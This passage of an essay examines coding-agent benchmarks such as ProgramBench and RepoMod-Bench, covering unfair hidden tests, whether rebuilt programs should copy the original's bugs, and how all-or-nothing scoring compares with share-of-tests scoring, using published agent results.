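Anticipating this kind of objection, Yang and colleagues argue that the agent can run any command that appears in a test and see the correct result. They also audited all 200 programs and found no test that used an undocumented flag or command.

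The `seqtk` example contradicts the audit. It is specific enough for anyone to check, and an agent that wrote tests while reading the source code could easily have come across a hidden command, so the audit probably missed this case. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of another coding benchmark, also suggests that such problems are common. An automated check flagged 27% of the tasks as broken and human reviewers flagged 34%, in some cases because hidden tests enforced requirements that nobody could have inferred from the task.

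Access to the original program helps only if the agent thinks of the right command. There are about 12 million possible command names of up to five lower-case letters, and trying them all within six hours would require about 570 runs per second. Such a search might be feasible for a small tool, but it has little to do with designing software. A model that remembered the source code of `seqtk` would have an easier time, so the test would partly measure memory.

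Models have now rebuilt some of the programs with all tests passing, so the benchmark as a whole is not impossible, although some critics said it was when every model scored zero. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks 2*, Yang recalls that people said the same about SWE-bench, the earlier benchmark of real software issues. For the remaining programs, a low score may reflect a hard program, an unfair test or both.

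MirrorCode's developers deal with the problem by vetting programs in advance, preferring those whose documentation comes close to a full specification. Yang and colleagues decided against this because they found such judgements too subjective to apply to hundreds of programs. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* tries to combine the two approaches in a new set of 50 tasks. Language models look for duplicate tests, leaked source code and unfair requirements, and people decide the difficult cases. Vetto builds such tasks and so has an interest in finding fault with the original set, but removing duplicates is worthwhile because, if 200 of 770 tests check the same option, one mistake can lower a replacement's score by a quarter.

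### Should a replacement copy the bugs?

Suppose `tally --top 0` prints every word instead of none. This is probably a mistake, but ProgramBench treats the original program's mistakes as correct, so a faithful copy has to repeat it. Yang and colleagues point out that even the eighth decimal place of a result can matter, for instance when calculating a satellite's path.

Compatibility is a good reason to copy some bugs. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year because the older spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 did, and correcting the date system would shift the dates in existing files. Someone may also have written a script that relies on `--top 0` to list all words. Exact copying is therefore the right standard when replacing an old program, as with McKeeman's compilers.

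Requiring a rebuilt program to reproduce the original's bugs makes the test a worse measure of programming skill, because an agent that builds a better `tally` loses points for every bug it leaves out. Copying bugs can also make code worse. An engineer who rebuilt some of MirrorCode's programs by hand described having to spoil a clean design to reproduce the original's odd values. The engineer used a fuzzer to look for edge cases but did not recall ever getting a perfect score.

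A tester could label each test as documented behaviour, undocumented behaviour or a suspected bug, and report a score for each group. The labels would involve some judgement, as Yang and colleagues warn, but readers could see how much of the total depends on them. Readers could also distinguish a replacement for `tally` that passes every documented test and fails only on `--top 0` from one that miscounts words.

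### Translated repositories

In RepoMod-Bench, agents can read the original program's source code, so they do not have to guess at hidden commands. Li and colleagues took 11,616 tests, mostly from the projects' own suites, and converted them to work through the command line or a web interface, so that the same tests can check the original and a translation into any language. The original had to pass all of them. Where a version in another language already existed, the researchers ran the tests on that too, which can reveal unfair tests that only the original's code can pass.

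The three benchmarks differ in several ways:

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode | RepoMod-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 | 21 |
| What the agent can use | Original program, documentation | Original program, documentation, most tests | Source code |
| What must match | Whatever each test checks | All of standard output and standard error | Whatever each test checks |
| Main score | Programs with all tests passed | Programs with all tests passed | Average share of tests passed |
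| Time limit | 6 hours | 7 days on the current leaderboard | 4 hours |

The agents, which used models from late 2025, did well only on small projects. On average, they passed 91.3% of the tests for projects with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, 66.9% for medium-sized projects and 15.3% for those above 50,000 lines. On large projects, they often stopped long before finishing. Their translations of the task manager Taskwarrior typically included 10 to 12 of its more than 52 commands.

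Differences between languages caused some failures. The secret scanner `gitleaks` relies on search patterns that Go and Rust interpret differently, and the agents using GPT-5.2 passed less than 6% of its tests. Li and colleagues call this difference a genuine barrier to translation, but both agents using Claude Opus 4.5 passed more than 90%, so agents could work around it.

### All tests or a share of them

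Since one mismatch refutes equivalence, it makes sense to require a replacement to pass every test. But the rule is very sensitive to the number of tests. By the same calculation as for missed differences, a program that passes each independent test with probability p passes all n of them with probability

pⁿ.

For the smallest, median and largest numbers of tests in ProgramBench, this gives:

| Chance of passing each test | 224 tests | 770 tests | 14,645 tests |
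|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11% | 0.04% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 80% | 46% | 0.00004% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 93% | 23% |

A program that has a 99.9% chance of passing each test has a 46% chance of passing all 770, if the tests are independent. Real tests are not independent, since one bug can break many of them and one correct feature can satisfy many. If the 770 tests formed 77 groups of ten that always passed or failed together, the chance of passing them all would be 93%.

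The share of tests passed has the opposite weakness, because one small bug can lower it drastically. In RepoMod-Bench, one agent translated `tokei`, which counts lines of code, into more than 3,000 lines of Go, but 96% of the tests failed because of a counting error of one line. Fixing the error might have taken a minute, yet the translation scored lower than many that lacked most of the original's features.

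The choice of score can even reverse a ranking. These are the results for the four agents in RepoMod-Bench, with the number of complete passes counted from the published scores:

| Agent | Model | Average share of tests passed | Projects with all tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.2% | 4 of 21 |
| OpenCode | GPT-5.2 | 43.0% | 4 of 21 |
| OpenCode | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.0% | 2 of 21 |
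| Codex CLI | GPT-5.2 | 30.4% | 5 of 21 |

Codex CLI had the lowest average but completely translated the most projects, leading by one. That lead is too small to show that it was the best agent, but judged by averages alone, it would look clearly the worst. Someone who needs a finished replacement would care more about the number of complete translations, while someone who plans to repair the result by hand might prefer a higher average.

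A similar gap appears when agents build new software. In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), agents built 17 web products, and a browser agent checked them with 544 test plans, an average of 32 per product. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds passed every plan. If failures were independent, a model that passed 98% of the plans would have only about 52% of its builds pass every plan, so the failures seem to have clustered in certain builds.

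Requiring every test to pass can also make progress look sudden. Across three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds on ViBench's public products rose from 3% to 53%. With 32 independent test plans per product, raising the chance of passing each one from 90% to 98% would produce almost exactly that rise. ProgramBench's climb from zero may likewise reflect many replacement programs that had needed only a few more fixes.
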